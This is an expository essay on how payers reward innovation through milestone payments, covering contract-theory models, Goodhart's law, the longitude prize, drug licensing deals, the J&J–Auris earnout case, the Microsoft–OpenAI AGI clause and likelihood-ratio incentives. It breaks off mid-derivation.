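# Paying for innovation on milestones that are imperfect signals of it

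## The contracting problem: paying for discovery that cannot be observed

A milestone payment falls due when a defined event occurs in a project. Suppose a charitable foundation with no laboratory wants a drug for a rare lung disease. It signs a contract with a small biotechnology company, promising $50 million if the company's compound improves patients' breathing by a stated amount in a trial of a stated size. The foundation hopes to get a drug that keeps patients alive. The trial result is the closest measure of this that the two sides can specify in advance, check afterwards and, if they disagree, take to court. Such a measure is a proxy for what the payer values.

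Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such agreements, calls the foundation the principal and the company the agent. The principal wants the innovation and writes the contract, and the agent does the research. The simplest contract is a flat fee, which is sometimes the right choice. In *Agency Costs and Innovation*, Bengt Holmström (1988) considers an adviser whose only job is to judge investments. The adviser has no reason to hide what he knows if he is paid a flat fee, and a bonus tied to results could only give him a reason to hide it.

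Research differs from advice because it takes effort the foundation cannot see. The same disappointing report may come from a scientist who worked hard on an idea that turned out to be wrong or from one who spent the year on another client's compound. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, so it can pay only for the results.

The company may also know more about its compound than the foundation does when they sign. A company with a good compound then struggles to distinguish itself from companies with bad ones, and Holmström notes that an entrepreneur in this position gets too little money and bears too much of the risk. Payment that depends on the trial helps somewhat, because a company that doubts its own compound has less reason to accept those terms. The scientists may also want to continue the project when the foundation would rather stop,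 because their value to other employers depends on having run it and on how it turned out.

### What hidden effort costs the payer

Jean Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) sets out the problem of hidden effort in a simple model he calls the R&D game. The agent chooses an effort e, which is also the probability of a useful innovation worth V to the principal. Effort costs the agent g(e), and each further unit costs more than the last. Someone who did the research alone and kept its full value would raise effort until its marginal cost, g′(e), equalled V. An agent who receives a reward y for success and nothing for failure stops earlier, where g′(e) = y. The principal anticipates this and picks the y that maximises e(V − y), the chance of success times what is left after paying the reward.

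In a hypothetical example, the drug is worth $100 million to the foundation, and effort that gives a probability e of success costs the company 100e² million dollars. The ideal effort gives a 50% chance of success. It costs $25 million and yields $50 million on average, for a surplus of $25 million. But the foundation's best offer is a reward of $50 million for success, and the company responds with effort that gives a 25% chance. The company then expects $12.5 million in pay against $6.25 million in costs, and the foundation expects to gain $12.5 million. Their combined surplus is $18.75 million, a quarter less than the ideal.

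If the foundation offered the full $100 million, the company would work exactly as hard as it should, but the foundation would be left with nothing unless it charged the company a fee. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes this arrangement as renting out the technology: an agent who does not mind risk pays a fixed fee, keeps all the output and chooses the ideal effort. In the example, the company would pay a fee of up to $25 million and find nothing half the time, and a small biotechnology company does not have that much money. Economists call this limit on what the agent can lose limited liability, and it is why the foundation cannot simply sell the project to the company. It also explains the $6.25 million that the company expects to earn above its costs. The foundation has to leave the company this surplus, called a rent, because the company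 would put in less effort if the reward were smaller.

In Tirole's model, scientists make a minimum effort even without a bonus, which he attributes to curiosity, ego or concern for a career. The contract has to pay for any effort beyond that.

### Why research is harder to contract on than routine work

So far we have assumed that the agent is indifferent to risk. Most people are not, and this makes research harder to contract for than ordinary work. Holmström lists five features of innovation projects that make them expensive to contract for: they usually fail but occasionally pay off hugely, nobody can foresee many of the situations that will arise, they run for years through several stages, they depend on human effort throughout, and they resemble no other project closely enough for comparison.

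He shows the effect of risk in a model where output x equals effort plus a random error, and the agent receives a salary plus a share α of the output. A bigger share makes the agent work harder, but it also exposes the agent to more luck, for which the principal must ultimately compensate. When effort costs ke²/2, the best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rkσ²),

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk, k how steeply the cost of effort climbs, and σ² the variance of the error. With no noise the agent should keep everything. If rkσ² equals 1, the share falls to a half, and if it equals 9, to a tenth. The surplus that the agent's effort creates shrinks in the same proportion. A sales job with steady monthly figures sits near the top of this range, and early drug research presumably sits near the bottom.

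Holmström accepts that incentives for innovation must tolerate failure, which means weaker rewards for output. In his model, the principal makes up for this by watching the agent more closely. The principal may also restrict the agent's other activities, because an agent with few other uses for his time needs a smaller bonus to work on the project. The case for such restrictions is stronger when the main task is measured poorly. It is also better to give innovative projects, whose results are noisy, and predictable routine projects to different people. If one person has both kinds and the principal sees only their total output, that person will have weak incentives for all of them.

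Holmström built this argument to explain why small firms seemed to produce a disproportionate share of important innovations, a pattern he admitted was open to dispute. His model shows how quickly a good incentive weakens as the measure behind it gets noisier, though it does not settle the question about small firms. His account of General Motors suggests that the payer can make the measure worse. After buying the computer services company EDS, General Motors continued to trade a separate class of shares tied to EDS's results, apparently to keep an outside check on EDS's managers. But the two managements quarrelled over the prices they charged each other, and General Motors could to some extent influence the share price, which no longer reflected the EDS managers' work as well as the share price before the purchase had.

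### Results that nobody can describe in advance

In Holmström's model, the parties can write x into the contract. Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, start from a harder case, in which the parties cannot specify the innovation in advance because the purpose of the research is to discover it. The foundation may contract for an inhaled compound and get a blood test that turns out to matter more.

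Once the result exists, its value is observable if both sides can see what it is worth. It is verifiable only if one of them can prove it to a court or an arbitrator, and a contract can depend only on what is verifiable. For example, scientists on both sides may agree that a compound is a breakthrough, but if one side later denies it, a judge may have no way to tell who is lying.

Aghion and Tirole propose contracting on ownership, since a contract can specify who will own an invention without describing it. In Tirole's simplified version, an independent company that owns its patent bargains with the foundation after the discovery and gets half the value as a licence fee. The foundation owns whatever its employees invent, so a scientist on its staff gets nothing extra for a discovery and makes only the minimum effort. Tirole thinks the same difficulty may explain why patents have survived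 despite the monopolies they create. A prize would be better in principle, but someone would have to describe the invention's value in advance or trust a judge to determine it later.

Tirole also doubts whether the inability to describe a discovery in advance matters as much as this suggests. A contract could fix a price at the start without describing the drug. Once the company has found something, it would describe it and offer it at that price. The foundation would either accept and pay or refuse and pay nothing, and the contract would forbid any further deal. The company would gain nothing by offering a worthless drug, and the foundation would have no reason to refuse one worth more than the price.

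The ban on further deals is the contract's weak point. Suppose the price is $80 million and the drug is worth $100 million. The foundation can refuse to pay, claim that the company has found nothing useful, and then renegotiate, getting the drug for $50 million under an even split. Tirole proves that when the parties can renegotiate like this, no contract of this kind can give the agent more than half the value. This limit did not matter in the earlier example, where the best reward was exactly half, but a funder who needed to offer more could not credibly promise it.

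Tirole uses a dialogue to debate whether a court would enforce the ban, and leaves the question unresolved. One side argues that no judge would stop two willing parties from making a trade that benefits both, and that they could disguise the trade anyway. The other replies that courts send people to prison even though doing so benefits nobody after the fact, and could protect their reputation by enforcing these clauses too. For a foundation signing a real contract, the first side seems closer to practice, and even Tirole's defender of elaborate contracts concedes that this contract is somewhat unrealistic.

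A milestone avoids a dispute over what the compound is worth, because the court needs to know only whether it passed the trial. But the foundation must accept any gap between passing the trial and being a good drug, and its payment gives the company a reason to widen that gap.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of this danger comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".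 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law dates from 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, restated it as a general rule that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target. This is broader than what Goodhart had said about money, and taken literally it is too strong, since many measures remain useful after someone starts paying for them. Goodhart also points out that the authority that sets a target often wants to show that it has met it, and may ignore others' manipulation of the figures. A foundation officer who has promised the trustees a successful trial is in much the same position.

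Steven Kerr's 1975 management article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" describes a version of this problem, in which organisations pay for one kind of behaviour and expect another. Holmström cites it in connection with the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. He also finds that the article offers little guidance on what to do instead.

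Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four kinds:

- Regressional failure occurs because a high score is partly luck or error. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players who are worse at basketball than their height suggested.
- Extremal failure occurs when the chase for a high score leads outside the range in which anyone had checked the measure, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register.
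- In causal failure, the person using the measure breaks the link by intervening. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills may find that their marks on one test no longer predict their marks on another as well.
- Adversarial failure is the work of someone else with different goals. The stock example, which may never have happened, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

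In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The note *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure does not feel like part of the original law and that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use. The second objection matters for contracts because nearly everything a company might do to earn its $50 million without finding a good drug would count as adversarial, even though these actions call for different remedies.

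### Six ways a milestone can fail

For someone drafting a contract, it is more useful to ask what has gone wrong with the payment.

- Nobody can prove whether the agent has earned it. Bremzen and Dower describe a drug-development alliance in which neither partner can easily observe the other's efforts, so the contract resorts to ambiguous terms such as "good efforts".
- The event says little about effort, because it is about as likely whether or not the agent did the work (the likelihood ratio measures this). In an example of Holmström's, a break-in may be evidence that a householder took too few precautions, but the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence.
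- It rewards the wrong thing. The company's compound eases breathing for the twelve weeks of the trial and does nothing for survival.
- A worthless project passes by luck. If one worthless compound in twenty passes the test, a company that tries twenty of them can expect one success.
- The agent fakes it. The company drops from its data the patients who got worse.
- The money comes, or stops, at the wrong time. A funder who dismisses a team after its first failure pushes it back towards methods it already knows, whereas Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, found that the best contract for trying new ones tolerates early failure and rewards success later on.

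## What can be verified: milestone clauses in real contracts

In the models described so far, a court either can or cannot establish a fact. In practice, courts can establish a good deal, but the cost of proof depends on how the parties drafted the clause. A precise definition lowers that cost, but it also ties payment to the exact event the drafters wrote down, even when that event no longer indicates the progress they meant to reward.

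### The longitude prize

In 1714 sailors could find their latitude but had no reliable way to find their longitude, or east-west position. Parliament noted in the preamble to the Longitude Act, reproduced in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers*, that several known methods were "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". It offered up to £20,000 for a better one. The full sum required accuracy to half a degree, or 30 nautical miles. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", a phrase Cambridge Digital Library quotes from the Act. Parliament left both decisions to twenty-four commissioners, according to the library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*. They could measure a method's accuracy but had to use their own judgment about whether it was practicable and useful.

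One possible method was to use a clock. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at the home port can work out how many degrees of longitude separate the ship from the port. If the clock is two minutes wrong, the calculated position is off by half a degree.

John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the problem. In 1761 his son William sailed for Jamaica with Harrison's fourth timekeeper, H4, which looked like a large pocket watch. *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica* states that to earn the full reward, it could gain or lose no more than 1 minute 54 seconds over 81 days. The usual account, repeated in the Royal Naval Association's *From wooden clocks to a global royal navy* (2021), is that the watch lost five seconds, an error of about one nautical mile. Ocean Navigator finds no good evidence for so small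 a figure. The commissioners, who became known as the Board of Longitude, thought luck might have played a part. They advanced Harrison £2,500 but insisted on a second trial, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

They had some reason to, because a single voyage may not distinguish a good watch from one that runs fast one week and slow the next. The second watch's errors can cancel out, so it shows nearly the right time on arrival.

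On the second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was off by 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, or 9.6 miles, by the Naval Historical Society's figures. That is about a third of the error the Act allowed. To judge the watch, the Board also needed to know the longitude of Barbados. Nevil Maskelyne, the astronomer it sent, worked this out from Jupiter's moons, and *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* reports that his answer was within 8.77 miles of the modern one. His error was therefore nearly as large as the watch's. The watch still passed, because even if the two errors had added together, the total would have been about 18 miles, which was within the Act's limit.

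In February 1765 the Board agreed that H4 had kept time within the Act's strictest limits. But according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, it recommended paying Harrison only £10,000, and only after he had explained how the watch worked. He would receive the other £10,000, less what he had already received, once other makers had shown they could produce similar timekeepers. Parliament made these terms law in May. The Harrisons replied that they had already earned the full reward under the 1714 Act and that the commissioners had changed the rules.

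The Board could reasonably argue that "practicable and useful" included being possible to copy. Parliament wanted sailors to know where they were, and one watch that only its maker could build would not achieve that. Later events support the Board's argument. Marine chronometers were very expensive at first, and they spread more widely only in the early 1800s, after other makers had simplified the design. The Map Room's *Harrison Reassessed* quotes the historian Jim Bennett, who doubts that Harrison solved the problem in a practical sense.

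But Harrison was complaining about what Parliament had promised, and on that he seems to have had the better case. In 1714, Parliament could have reserved half the prize for a second maker, but did not. If a payer can add a condition after seeing the result, an inventor has to discount the prize from the start. By the second trial, it was also much harder to attribute the result to luck.

The quarrel continued after Harrison met the first of the new conditions. In August 1765 he took the watch apart and explained it under oath to six men the Board had appointed and to Maskelyne, who was by then a commissioner. Maskelyne then tested it at Greenwich for ten months, and it did badly. He reported that it gained nearly 20 seconds a day and concluded that nobody could take it apart and reassemble it without changing its rate. Harrison disputed the findings in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published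 by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*. He also had grounds to question Maskelyne's role as tester, since Maskelyne had been trying out rival astronomical methods on the Barbados voyage. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about how to test, who should judge, what Harrison had to disclose and whether others could copy his watch, with accusations of self-interest. The dispute ended in 1773, after Parliament had given Harrison a generous sum, though less than he thought he was owed.

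### Milestones and royalties in drug deals

Harrison learned only after his second trial that half the money depended on other clockmakers, whereas the parties to a modern drug licence agree before they sign how to divide the money among several events. Typically, a small biotechnology company develops a compound far enough to show that the idea works, then licenses it to a large pharmaceutical company, which pays for the trials and sells the drug. *Milestone Payments or Royalties?* (Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve, 2008) describes the three kinds of payment the buyer usually makes: an upfront fee at signing, a milestone payment when a phase of development succeeds, and a royalty, paid as a percentage of sales. Dividing the price this way also lets the buyer stop paying if the project fails.

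Universities use a similar mixture when they license inventions. *Shirking, sharing risk and shelving* (Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby, 2009) draws on surveys from around 2001 of 62 American university licensing offices and 112 firms. Of the offices, 97% said they often or almost always charged royalties, 92% upfront fees, 89% annual fees and 72% milestone payments. The milestones included the start of animal or clinical trials, a prototype, a level of earnings and a business plan. All of these are fairly easy to verify, but a business plan is very weak evidence that an invention works.

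The firms reported that 46% of the university inventions they licensed failed, and that 47% of those failures were for purely technical reasons. So about one in five licensed inventions failed only because the technology did not work, and roughly a quarter failed at least partly for some other reason, such as a poor market. A firm that pays when the technology works may therefore pay for some inventions that never earn anything.

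A royalty already rewards success, but it can also reduce sales, which Dechenaux and colleagues give as a reason to add a milestone payment. Suppose a pill costs $2 to make, the firm owes the university $1 for each one it sells, and a hospital will pay $2.50. The firm would gain 50 cents on the sale without the royalty but lose 50 cents with it, so it does not sell, even though the pill is worth more to the hospital than it costs to make. A milestone payment is a lump sum, so it does not affect how many pills the firm chooses to sell afterwards.

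In their model, the main reason to pay on success is to keep the inventor involved. Early inventions often need the inventor's help, but many inventors would rather return to research. Universities pass on part of their licence income to the inventor, 40% on average in the survey, so a payment on technical success gives the inventor a reason to stay. At that share, the firm has to pay $2.5 million for the inventor to receive $1 million. If nobody minds risk and the firm intends to develop the invention, the best contract has a payment on technical success, perhaps an upfront fee, and no royalty. Royalties become worthwhile only if the parties dislike risk, because a firm paying royalties owes little when sales are poor. The survey offers some support for this account, since firms rated milestones as by far the most important payment term when an invention needed the inventor's cooperation.

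Crama and colleagues give a different reason: buyers and sellers disagree about the odds of success. Their work began with Phytopharm, a British company that was starting to negotiate a licence and faced a dispute over its product's chance of passing trials. Suppose the seller puts that chance at 60% and the buyer puts it at 40%. By their own estimates, a $50 million milestone is worth $30 million to the seller and costs the buyer only $20 million. Both would prefer it to an upfront payment of $25 million. A seller who is more confident than the buyer should therefore take at least part of the price on completion.

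The seller cannot see the buyer's true estimate, so the buyer can bargain for better terms by sounding more doubtful than it is. Crama and colleagues find that the seller should rely less on royalties the more highly the buyer values the project, and that only a seller who dislikes risk should ask for both an upfront fee and a milestone.

In these contracts, the buyer does most of the work after signing. This reverses the usual problem of hidden effort, because the company that owes the money also strongly influences whether it falls due. Sellers often complain about this. In 2005 Gilead accused Roche of doing a poor job of making and promoting the flu drug Tamiflu, and Nektar later blamed Pfizer's marketing when Pfizer withdrew the inhaled insulin Exubera.

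### The Auris surgical robots

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a start-up with two surgical robots. Monarch helped doctors reach and diagnose lung tumours, and iPlatform was for abdominal operations. J&J paid $3.4 billion at closing and promised an earnout, a deferred payment of up to $2.35 billion more if the business reached ten milestones. J&J's own robot, Verb, was behind schedule, and Auris's managers worried that J&J would treat iPlatform as a rival.

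The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) lists the milestones. Every regulatory milestone required a "510(k) premarket notification", the clearance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

| Milestone | Deadline | Payment | Damages, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
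| iPlatform cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | End of 2021 | $400 million | $300 million at trial, none after appeal |
| iPlatform cleared for four broader groups of procedures | End of 2023 | $150 million each | $120 million each |
| Either robot cleared for a procedure inside the digestive tract | End of 2023 | $150 million | $120 million |
| Monarch cleared for urology | End of 2020 | $100 million | None |
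| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased soft tissue | End of 2022 | $100 million | $60.9 million, for fraud |
| Robot sales of $575 million | End of 2022 | $500 million | None |
| Robot sales of $1.65 billion | End of 2024 | $500 million | None |

Auris also negotiated a requirement that J&J pursue the regulatory milestones with "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract defined as J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential. In deciding how much effort that meant, J&J could weigh ten factors, including safety, competition, regulatory difficulty and expected profit. It also promised not to act with the intention of avoiding an earnout, and not to consider the cost of an earnout in its decisions.

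Within days of closing, J&J set up an internal contest between iPlatform and Verb. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven demanding procedures on both robots. Auris had to take more than 80 people off its development plan to get an early prototype ready. iPlatform won, and J&J then combined the two programmes and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the model still included full payment of the Auris milestones. The valuation improved, he wrote, "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

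J&J had a commercial argument for some of this. Auris had planned to seek clearance for simple operations first and add harder ones later, as was usual in the industry. J&J wanted to start with a complex gastric bypass because a more capable robot would compete better with the market leader. One executive complained that the Auris team cared more about quick clearance than about a great product. In J&J's view, the milestone gave the engineers a reason to work on something other than the product the company wanted to sell.

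In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that first-generation surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. iPlatform would instead need De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. J&J's staff expected this to add about sixty days, and Auris had allowed five months of slack. J&J nonetheless wrote the value of all the milestones down to zero in April 2020, which gave it an accounting gain of about $984 million. By the end of 2021 it had abandoned iPlatform without submitting it for approval.

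Auris's former shareholders sued, and Will (2024) ruled largely in their favour in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* after a ten-day trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery. She compared iPlatform with Velys, an orthopaedic robot that J&J treated as a priority and never put through a similar contest or merger. She found that J&J had fallen short of that standard with iPlatform and had welcomed the delays because they could save it from paying. The first milestone required 510(k) clearance, which was no longer available, but she held that J&J still had to seek De Novo approval under the duty of good faith that Delaware law implies in every contract.

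To calculate damages, she multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by its chance of success, as the parties had estimated it before the merger. This gave 75% of $400 million plus 80% of $750 million, or $900 million. She added damages for fraud over the Monarch soft-tissue milestone. J&J's chief executive had told Auris that this payment was as good as money up front, when J&J already knew that a patient in a related study had died and that the FDA was investigating. With interest, the total came to just over $1 billion.

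In January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld most of the decision but removed the $300 million for the first milestone. LeGrow pointed out that De Novo classification already existed when the parties signed, and that the FDA had told Auris in October 2018 that it was unclear whether 510(k) was appropriate for iPlatform. The parties could have written "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway". The court upheld the awards for the later milestones because a robot approved through De Novo could then have served as the comparison device for further 510(k) applications. Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million and calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

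The shareholders thus lost $300 million under the contract's most precise term, because of a change in procedure that the trial court had found immaterial for iPlatform. That result can reasonably be defended. J&J cited approval rates of 84–86% for 510(k) applications and at best 50% for De Novo, so a buyer asked to accept approval by either route might have offered less. Parties would also have little reason to negotiate precise terms if courts replaced them with what the parties probably meant.

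By contrast, the vague promise of reasonable effort supported $600 million in damages. The breach could be proved because Velys provided a benchmark inside J&J and executives had put their reasons in writing. The promise did not guarantee success. J&J tried and failed to persuade the FDA that Monarch did not need a new clinical trial, and it missed the soft-tissue deadline. Will still found those efforts reasonable because J&J had been trying to reach the milestone.

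But enforcing the promise took more than 1.5 million documents, 32 trial witnesses and over five years of litigation. A small company owed $5 million could not have afforded that, and a buyer whose executives wrote less down might have won.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI depended on an event much harder to define than FDA clearance. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it depends on prices and competitors as well as on what the system can do. In October 2025 the companies announced, in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's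 weblog, that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. That April, however, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, which it said would be simpler and more predictable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the amendment removed the AGI clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it royalties through 2030. These dates are easy to verify, but the terms no longer depend on what OpenAI discovers.

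### Paying on judgement

When the parties cannot define what they want, they can leave the payment to the payer's judgement. A research director might promise a bonus for a good year's work and decide in December whether the year was good. A court is unlikely to enforce such a promise, but the director can reward work that no clause would have described. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy work out when a payer will keep such a promise.

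In their model, a firm and a worker deal with each other year after year. The worker's effort, a, is the probability of a contribution that both of them can see but neither can prove in court. There is also a verifiable measure, which records a success with probability μa. The number μ averages one but varies with circumstances, and the worker knows its value before deciding how hard to work. The firm offers a bonus β on the measure, which a court will enforce, and promises a bonus b for the contribution itself. If effort costs the worker γa², the worker chooses

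a = (b + μβ) / 2γ.

The promised bonus b has the same effect whatever the circumstances. The enforceable bonus β makes the worker try hardest when effort raises the measure most, which may not be when effort is most valuable to the firm. For example, a company that earns a fee for each patient it enrols in a trial will work hardest where patients are easy to recruit, even if the drug most needs testing elsewhere. The firm would therefore rely on b alone if the worker could trust the firm to pay it.

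The trouble comes after a good year, when the firm can save the bonus by claiming that the year was not good. If it does, the worker stops believing its promises, and from then on they can use only the enforceable part of the contract. The firm pays as long as

b ≤ (V − F) / r,

where V is its yearly profit while the worker trusts it, F is its yearly profit after trust has gone, and r is the interest rate. The right-hand side is what the relationship is worth to the firm today.

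Payment on judgement needs a lasting relationship. Suppose a foundation has promised a company a $20 million bonus, and their alliance is worth $5 million a year to the foundation with trust and $2 million without it. At an interest rate of 10%, losing the company's trust would cost the foundation $30 million, so it pays the bonus. At 20%, the loss would be only $15 million, and the foundation would do better to break its promise. A strong chance that the alliance will end soon has the same effect as a high interest rate, because it makes future gains count for less.

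A better verifiable measure can also destroy trust. Suppose a more accurate trial raises the value to the foundation of a contract based on the trial alone from $2 million a year to $3.5 million. If the alliance with trust is still worth $5 million a year, breaking the promise now costs the foundation only $15 million at 10%. It would no longer pay the $20 million bonus, and the company, knowing this, would not work for it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that a good enough enforceable contract can leave no such promise credible, including promises that would otherwise have produced the ideal effort.

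The opposite can happen when the measure is poor. If a contract based on the trial alone would not be worth signing, F is zero, and a small improvement in the trial leaves it at zero. The improvement still makes the alliance more valuable while trust lasts, so the foundation has more to lose by cheating. In that case a payer should use the measure and judgement together.

This kind of promise is especially hard to sustain in innovation, because the rewards are large and rare and a success often ends the project. Once the deal had closed, the Auris shareholders had nothing more to sell to J&J. If the $2.35 billion had depended on J&J's judgement alone, its only reason to pay would have been its reputation with future sellers. A foundation that funds dozens of small companies is better placed to make such promises, provided that the companies hear how it treats the others.

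In the model, both sides can also recognise a good result, but Harrison and the Board of Longitude may have disagreed sincerely about whether his watch was a practical solution. When the two sides disagree like this, the agent can conclude that an honest payer has cheated, and trust breaks down.

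## Which milestones are evidence of effort: the likelihood ratio

A useful milestone is one the agent is much more likely to reach if it works than if it does not. A milestone that is easy to verify can still fail this test. Suppose the foundation offers the biotechnology company a bonus for enrolling the first patient in its trial. Both sides can check this, but a company that had neglected its compound all year could probably do it too, so the bonus would give the company little reason to do the research.

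### How pay follows the evidence

Holmström makes this idea precise with a model in which the agent either works hard (H) or does little (L), and at the same pay it would rather do little. The principal sees only a result x, such as the average improvement in patients' breathing. Luck also affects the result, so each value of x has probability fH(x) if the agent works hard and fL(x) if it does little. A payment of s gives the agent satisfaction u(s). Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the agent dislikes risk. The principal does not mind risk and wants to get hard work for the lowest average pay.

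The agent must prefer working hard to doing little, and it must prefer the contract to its best alternative. In the cheapest contract that meets both conditions, the payment s(x) for each result satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − fL(x)/fH(x)].

On the left, u′(s) is the satisfaction that one more dollar brings to an agent who already gets s. Its reciprocal, 1/u′(s), is the number of dollars needed to add one unit of satisfaction. It rises with s, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay.

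On the right, λ reflects the cost of getting the agent to sign and sets the general level of pay. If λ were the only term, the agent would get the same salary whatever happened, which is the cheapest way to pay someone who dislikes risk. The number μ reflects the cost of giving the agent a reason to work. It is positive whenever the principal wants hard work, and it determines how far pay departs from the flat salary.

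The bracket compares the two probabilities. If a result is twice as likely with hard work as without it, the bracket equals one half and pay rises above the flat salary. If the result is equally likely either way, the bracket is zero and pay equals the flat salary. If it is twice as likely without hard work, the bracket is −1 and pay falls below the flat salary. The result affects pay only through the likelihood ratio, fH(x)/fL(x), and its value to the principal does not enter the formula.

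*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström 1979) applies a version of the formula to a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If we measure time in years and money in thousands of dollars, the machine in the paper's example earns $1,000 for each year it runs. The best contract pays the repairman $250 if the machine lasts half a year, its average life under that contract. He gets about $560 if it lasts a full year and about $60 if it breaks down at once. The penalty for an immediate breakdown is smaller than the bonus for a full year partly because machines often break down early even after careful work, so an early breakdown is only weak evidence of low effort. Under this contract, he works half as hard as he would if the owner could watch him.

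In the model, the principal knows that the agent worked hard before it sees any result, because it designed the contract to make hard work the agent's better choice. It therefore doesn't infer effort from the result, although the discussion so far may suggest that it does. When the compound fails, the company loses money even though the foundation knows that luck was to blame.

The puzzle disappears if we ask how a payment affects the agent before it chooses its effort. Suppose the principal pays slightly more for some result x. An agent who works hard collects the extra money with probability fH(x), and an agent who does little collects it with probability fL(x). The difference, fH(x) − fL(x), is the added reason to work. The expected cost to the principal is proportional to fH(x), because it expects hard work. The incentive it gets for each dollar is therefore proportional to

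[fH(x) − fL(x)] / fH(x) = 1 − fL(x)/fH(x),

which is the bracket in the formula. The principal needs the likelihood ratio to make laziness unattractive, even though it never expects the agent to be lazy.

Holmström's 1979 paper also describes this term as a ratio of benefit to cost. Holmström concedes that the language of inference is not quite accurate, but thinks it matches how people reason in practice. The foundation still has to impose the penalty. If it excused every failure because it felt sure the company had tried, the company would come to expect this and have no reason to try.

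### When an extra signal is worth using

The same reasoning shows when a further measure, y, belongs in the contract. Holmström and Steven Shavell each showed in 1979 that it does exactly when it adds information about what the agent did, given the result x. This is the informativeness principle. Formally, y is useless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x).

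Effort e affects the result x through g, but for any given x it has no further effect on y. Making pay depend on y would therefore only expose the agent to more luck.

Holmström gives the example of burglary insurance. Suppose good locks cut the yearly chance of a burglary from 10% to 5%. Half of all burglaries cost $1,000 and half cost $10,000, whether or not the house had good locks. Each size of loss is then twice as likely without good locks, so both are equally strong evidence of carelessness, and the householder should bear the same amount of either. An insurance deductible does this by having the householder pay, say, the first $500 of any claim and the insurer pay the rest. If the householder could also limit the loss, for instance by keeping jewellery in a safe, a large loss would be stronger evidence of carelessness than a small one, and the householder should bear more of it.

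The foundation may be in a similar position. Perhaps the company's effort determines whether it finds a working compound, but chemistry determines how well the compound works. A company that dislikes risk should then get the same bonus for a modest improvement in breathing as for a large one, because the large improvement is no better evidence of effort, even though the foundation values it more.

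A signal can also be useful as evidence about luck. Holmström extends the repairman example by adding a component the repairman does not control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the owner should pay the repairman more when the added component was the one that failed. That failure never counts against him, because the parts he looked after were still running. Similarly, if rival companies' compounds for the same disease also failed, the company's own failure is weaker evidence that it made little effort.

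Accountants often hold that people should answer only for what they control, and a company does not control its rivals. Holmström replies that the company's result already depends on outside luck, and that comparing it with rivals' results can remove some of that luck. He also warns that such comparisons can harm cooperation between people who must work together.

Noise alone never disqualifies a free signal, because the principal can let only a little money depend on it. Suppose a site inspector's report is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Halving the amount that depends on the report halves the extra reason to work, but cuts the cost of the extra risk to about a quarter. At some small enough amount, the gain must exceed the cost. But as Holmström notes, the result does not show how much a signal is worth, and it may fail if the parties can use only simple kinds of contract.

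### Why a rare milestone can be cheaper

The calculation is simpler for a company that does not mind risk but has no money to lose, so that the worst the foundation can do is pay it nothing. Effort costs the company c. The company meets the milestone with probability pH if it works and pL if it does not. A bonus b makes it willing to work if

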